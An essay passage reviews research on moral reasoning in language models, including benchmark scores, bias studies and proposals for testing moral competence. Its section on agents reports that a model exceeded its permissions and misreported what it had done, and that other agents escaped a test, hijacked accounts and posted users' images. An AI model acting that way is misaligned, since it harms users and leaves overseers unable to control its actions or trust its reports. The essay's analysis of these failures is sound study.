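The nurse could tell a general-purpose language model about the patient who pushed his tablets away, in the words she would use with a colleague. Nobody has to score the options or write causal equations first. The model can suggest what the gesture might mean, mention duties the nurse hadn't thought of, and explain how a utilitarian and a Kantian would see the case. Delphi also accepted plain sentences, but it returned only a short verdict.

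This greatly reduces the need for hand-coded input and a fixed list of considerations, which held back the older systems. Developers also don't have to build a language model around one theory. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to reason about dilemmas within one of five theories and scored them against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. The models averaged 65.9% for Kantian ethics, 64.8% for act utilitarianism and 58.0% for virtue ethics, which few earlier designers had tried to program. Scores varied widely between models. On virtue ethics, for example, Qwen3-235B scored 74.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9%.

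A model that discusses a case well may still be unfit to act in it. It could give good answers for bad reasons, for example because the case resembles a familiar one. It could also reason well in conversation and then behave badly when it controls a computer. Showing that a model gives good answers, has relevant reasons and behaves reliably therefore requires separate evidence for each.

### How GPT-4's advice compared with an ethicist's

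In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 readers' moral questions from The Ethicist, his New York Times column. The newspaper published all 20 after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so the model could not simply repeat his answers. The researchers also showed GPT-4 one of his replies so that a difference in style wouldn't reveal which advice was GPT-4's.

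The participants in a pilot in autumn 2023 were members of the public, MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy. None of them were told who had written which advice. Those who rated single pieces of advice gave the two sources similar ratings for usefulness. Others saw both answers and chose the more useful one.

| Participants | Choices in favour of GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
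| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |

Only the public's preference was statistically significant on its own. Eleven experts made this comparison, which is too few to show that experts prefer GPT-4's advice, but they clearly saw some merit in it.

In a later experiment with 642 members of the public, people who had seen no advice chose AI over a human expert for 27.4% of the dilemmas. When people could read both answers, they chose the AI's 46.8% of the time with the sources labelled and 53.7% of the time without labels. Meincke and colleagues note that the first figure isn't fully comparable with the others, because the first group chose a source to consult and the others judged which answer was more useful. The effect of the labels is clearer, since people chose the same advice about seven percentage points less often when they knew a machine had written it.

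These results are good evidence that a 2023 model could write moral advice that people value. They are weaker evidence that the advice was right, since a fluent answer can seem useful even if its argument is bad. Also, the readers who wrote to the newspaper had already noticed a moral problem and decided which facts to include.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the verdict

Chiu and colleagues tried to measure the reasoning itself. They recruited 53 experts, most with doctorates, to write criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed each set. In one dilemma, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal as a sign of affection, and the user wonders whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

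The 23,018 criteria have weights from −3 (critically harmful) to 3 (critically important). A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100. The language model GPT-oss-120b judges whether a response meets each criterion, and its judgments matched those of human experts fairly well.

The team applied the criteria mainly to reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. This table gives the percentage of criteria that the traces satisfied on the 500 dilemmas the team used.

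| What a good trace does | Average of 14 models | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies what matters | 52.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 32.1 |
| Reasons clearly | 53.6 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 33.6 |
| Weighs considerations against each other | 47.9 | 51.5 | 43.3 | 26.9 |
| Helps the user towards a decision | 50.1 | 67.6 | 32.3 | 29.4 |
| Avoids harmful advice | 81.1 | 84.6 | 82.5 | 79.7 |

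(The paper's text gives the average for weighing considerations as 41.5%, but the 14 individual scores average 47.9%.)

The models did best at avoiding harmful advice, which a vague answer can also do. They did worst at weighing considerations, the one step the Andersons built MedEthEx to perform. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, GPT-5-mini connected students' reliance on the tutor with worse results in their next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

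Model size did not predict the scores. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest, possibly because small models spell out more of their steps. The scores also had almost no correlation with results in mathematics or coding. Models that are better in general may therefore not be better at what the scores were meant to measure, or traces may be a poor way to measure it.

The traces may be unreliable evidence, because companies such as OpenAI and Google usually release only a summary of each trace, and a short summary can leave out considerations that the model used. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces received some of the lowest scores, but its final answers ranked first when other researchers graded the answers of 13 models against the same criteria.

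### Whether the criteria were too strict

Those researchers, Zhu and Lazar (2026), argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are, because nobody includes every relevant consideration in one answer. They therefore had the models write criteria for a good answer to each of 100 dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, and measured how much of the philosophers' list each model's list covered.

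| Model | Coverage by the model's own list | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can identify most of what matters in a dilemma. In the table, however, lists from Mistral 7B, a small, old model, covered more of the philosophers' criteria than lists from the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either Mistral 7B has about as much moral knowledge as Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a list of generic points, such as considering everyone affected, is enough to match most of the criteria.

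In 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points across 11 models that the philosophers' lists lacked, and 2,542 that only the philosophers had. But 3,388 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom, framing or uncertainty, such as advice to separate facts from assumptions. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this advice about how to reason may not count as moral considerations. In the other main categories, which cover consequences, duties and roles, the models had 1,448 extra points and the philosophers 1,330.

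They then revised the benchmark. The philosophers had been told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the 11,450 criteria broke this rule and proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The revision enforced the benchmark's own rule, so it was fair in principle. But more general criteria are easier to meet, and the two models that rewrote them were among the 13 that benefited. The new scores also barely separate the models. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest, scored 89.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.9. Some of the deleted detail may have distinguished an answer about this friend and this meal from an answer about friendship in general.

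Zhu and Lazar's warning against taking a low score to mean that a model does worse than humans is better supported. Chiu and colleagues asked philosophers to write good analyses of 30 dilemmas, about 500 words each, and two groups of these analyses averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1. Careful experts evidently leave out much of what other experts want to see.

There is strong evidence that current models can list the relevant considerations in a prepared dilemma. The evidence that they weigh these considerations well is weaker, and Zhu and Lazar say that such criteria cannot check whether a recommendation follows from the weighing.

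### When a label changes the verdict

If a model answers for relevant reasons, irrelevant changes to the question shouldn't affect the answer. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with people from the United States on moral dilemmas. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 people. People tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing, and this bias was stronger in the models.

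A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. According to the preprint, GPT-4o was an exception. If the nurse asks whether she should accept the refusal, a model with this bias might answer no. It might also answer no if she asks instead whether she should try again to persuade the patient, which would contradict its first answer. People didn't show this bias. A third study found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

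The biases probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, judging by Cheung and colleagues' comparison of models with and without it. If so, developers might be able to remove them, but ordinary product training can also change a model's moral advice without anyone having decided that doing nothing is morally safer.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels on the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answer. It concludes that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models are invalid because the way researchers presented the options distorted the results.

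Newer models have since replaced the ones used in these experiments and may judge more consistently. But Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity.

People are inconsistent too, but in the kidney studies they mostly wavered between patients they considered nearly equal, whereas Shaw and colleagues found large shifts in models' answers to fairly clear cases. A nurse may reasonably be unsure about a close call, but she would lose her colleagues' trust if her view of a clear case depended on which option came first.

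### What would count as moral competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) from Google DeepMind and several universities propose a way to test for relevant reasons. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The distinction matters because nobody can test a model on every case it will meet, but we can expect a model that succeeds for the right reasons to succeed in new cases too. According to UAB, one co-author's university, evidence of moral competence is needed before anyone relies on a model for decisions such as allocating organs.

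Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties. First, a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the facsimile problem. Second, moral decisions depend on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. Third, people in different places accept different moral standards, and a model can produce answers from several incompatible standpoints. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this ability as a sign that the model has no stable standpoint of its own. A model's ability to explain both Kant and Bentham therefore comes with a versatility that makes its recommendations harder to predict.

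The roadmap calls for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. In the ward example, an adversarial test might change the patient's name or the order of the options and check that the advice stays the same. A confirmatory test might add that the patient is confused by a fever and check that the advice changes for that reason. A model that had only memorised a standard answer about refused treatment could pass one of these tests, but it would have difficulty passing many of both kinds.

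Many existing tests leave out the first step of a moral decision, which is identifying the morally relevant features. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers rely too much on ready-made scenarios in which these features are already obvious. They propose measuring five abilities: identifying the relevant features, weighting them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. A good response to the nurse that shows the last ability might be to ask what the patient said before recommending anything. Zhu and Lazar report that models in this study performed as well as humans or better under favourable conditions, but that irrelevant factors could still shift the models' judgements.

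Two other projects suggest that noticing remains difficult. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could support people's moral deliberation. They found persistent weaknesses in abductive reasoning, which means working from details to the explanation that fits them best, as the nurse does when she sees the tray and suspects a refusal. Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2025 benchmark, EgoNormia, which uses video filmed from a person's own viewpoint to test whether models understand the norms that apply. The best models still performed far below humans. Better models have appeared since, but in a video of the ward they would have to notice for themselves what mattered, which a written description would have stated.

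The philosopher Seth Lazar worked on both the critical paper by Kilov and colleagues and the optimistic reply to MoReBench. He also co-wrote *Beyond Verdicts*, which warns that existing tests may not measure the abilities models need in practice. These positions are compatible because a model can reason better about written dilemmas than its critics think and still fail when nobody has written the dilemma down.

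*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes a test for structural conditions that competent moral reasoning would have to meet, instead of using human answers as the standard. This avoids having to decide whose morality is correct, but a model could meet such conditions and still have terrible values, for example by being consistently bigoted.

Some philosophers would object to the word "competence". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. This objection concerns moral agency more than testing. A hospital would still want to know whether a model's advice depends on a patient's fever or on the order in which the options are listed.

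### When agents exceeded their instructions

Developers now let language models act as agents that run programs, use websites and carry out long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved one such model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

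According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less prone to giving up early, a tendency OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within limits. The same difficulty arises in human work, as when a hospital wants an assistant to keep pursuing a delayed prescription without using the doctor's password.

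Earlier in 2026, other OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test while trying to complete their assignment. Digital Trends reports that they took over outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI found more than 50 instances of its agents posting users' images to photo-sharing websites.

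These events show unreliable conduct, but they don't directly measure a gap between judgement and conduct. To measure that gap, researchers would have to ask a model whether an agent may use an account without permission, then give the same model the opportunity to use one and see what it does. MoReBench doesn't test this even in its dilemmas about AI agents, because the model only writes about what it should do. The news reports also give no failure rates.

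Still, the agents had probably learned that breaking into other people's systems is wrong. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, could list most of the considerations that philosophers raised in far subtler cases. An agent might misjudge what its instructions allow, which would be a failure to understand the situation. That explanation works less well for a model that misreports its actions afterwards.

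### How much of a moral agent is still missing

An optimist can say that the hard part was always handling many kinds of situations. MedEthEx could handle one dilemma, and an engineer had to start again to make it handle another. Language models deal with meals, medicine and chess tutors without special preparation, which comes much closer to the "variety of situations" that Moor required of an explicit ethical agent. This also fits Wallach and colleagues' view that a machine may not need a special moral sense.

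On this view, sensitivity to labels and overreaching agents are faults that training can fix. OpenAI plans to find the cause of Astra's behaviour and, according to Engadget, to use reinforcement learning to reward the right conduct. Optimists can add that people also contradict themselves, invent reasons for their actions afterwards and break rules they believe in, yet we still consider them moral agents.

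A sceptic will reply that a model's breadth makes its missing parts more dangerous. The older programs failed in narrow, predictable ways, and nobody would have given Jeremy access to a hospital's computers. People may trust a model more than its conduct deserves because it can discuss any moral question persuasively. The comparison with people also has limits. When a nurse breaks a rule, her colleagues can ask her why, hold her to her answer and expect it to affect what she does next time. Holding a model to its stated reasons achieves little if they change with the wording of the question.

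Astra was more capable than its predecessor but worse at staying within its limits, which counts against the optimistic view that sound conduct follows from general ability. One model is a small sample, and OpenAI may correct the fault, but for now better judgement in conversation does not guarantee better behaviour.

How much this matters depends on the model's job. A nurse who only wants advice can use most of what a language model offers, because she can ask the question in two ways, ignore a bad answer and talk to the patient. Breadth of judgement is a large part of what she needs from the model. A hospital that lets the model change prescriptions or contact relatives needs evidence about what the model does with that access, and a high score on written dilemmas doesn't provide it.
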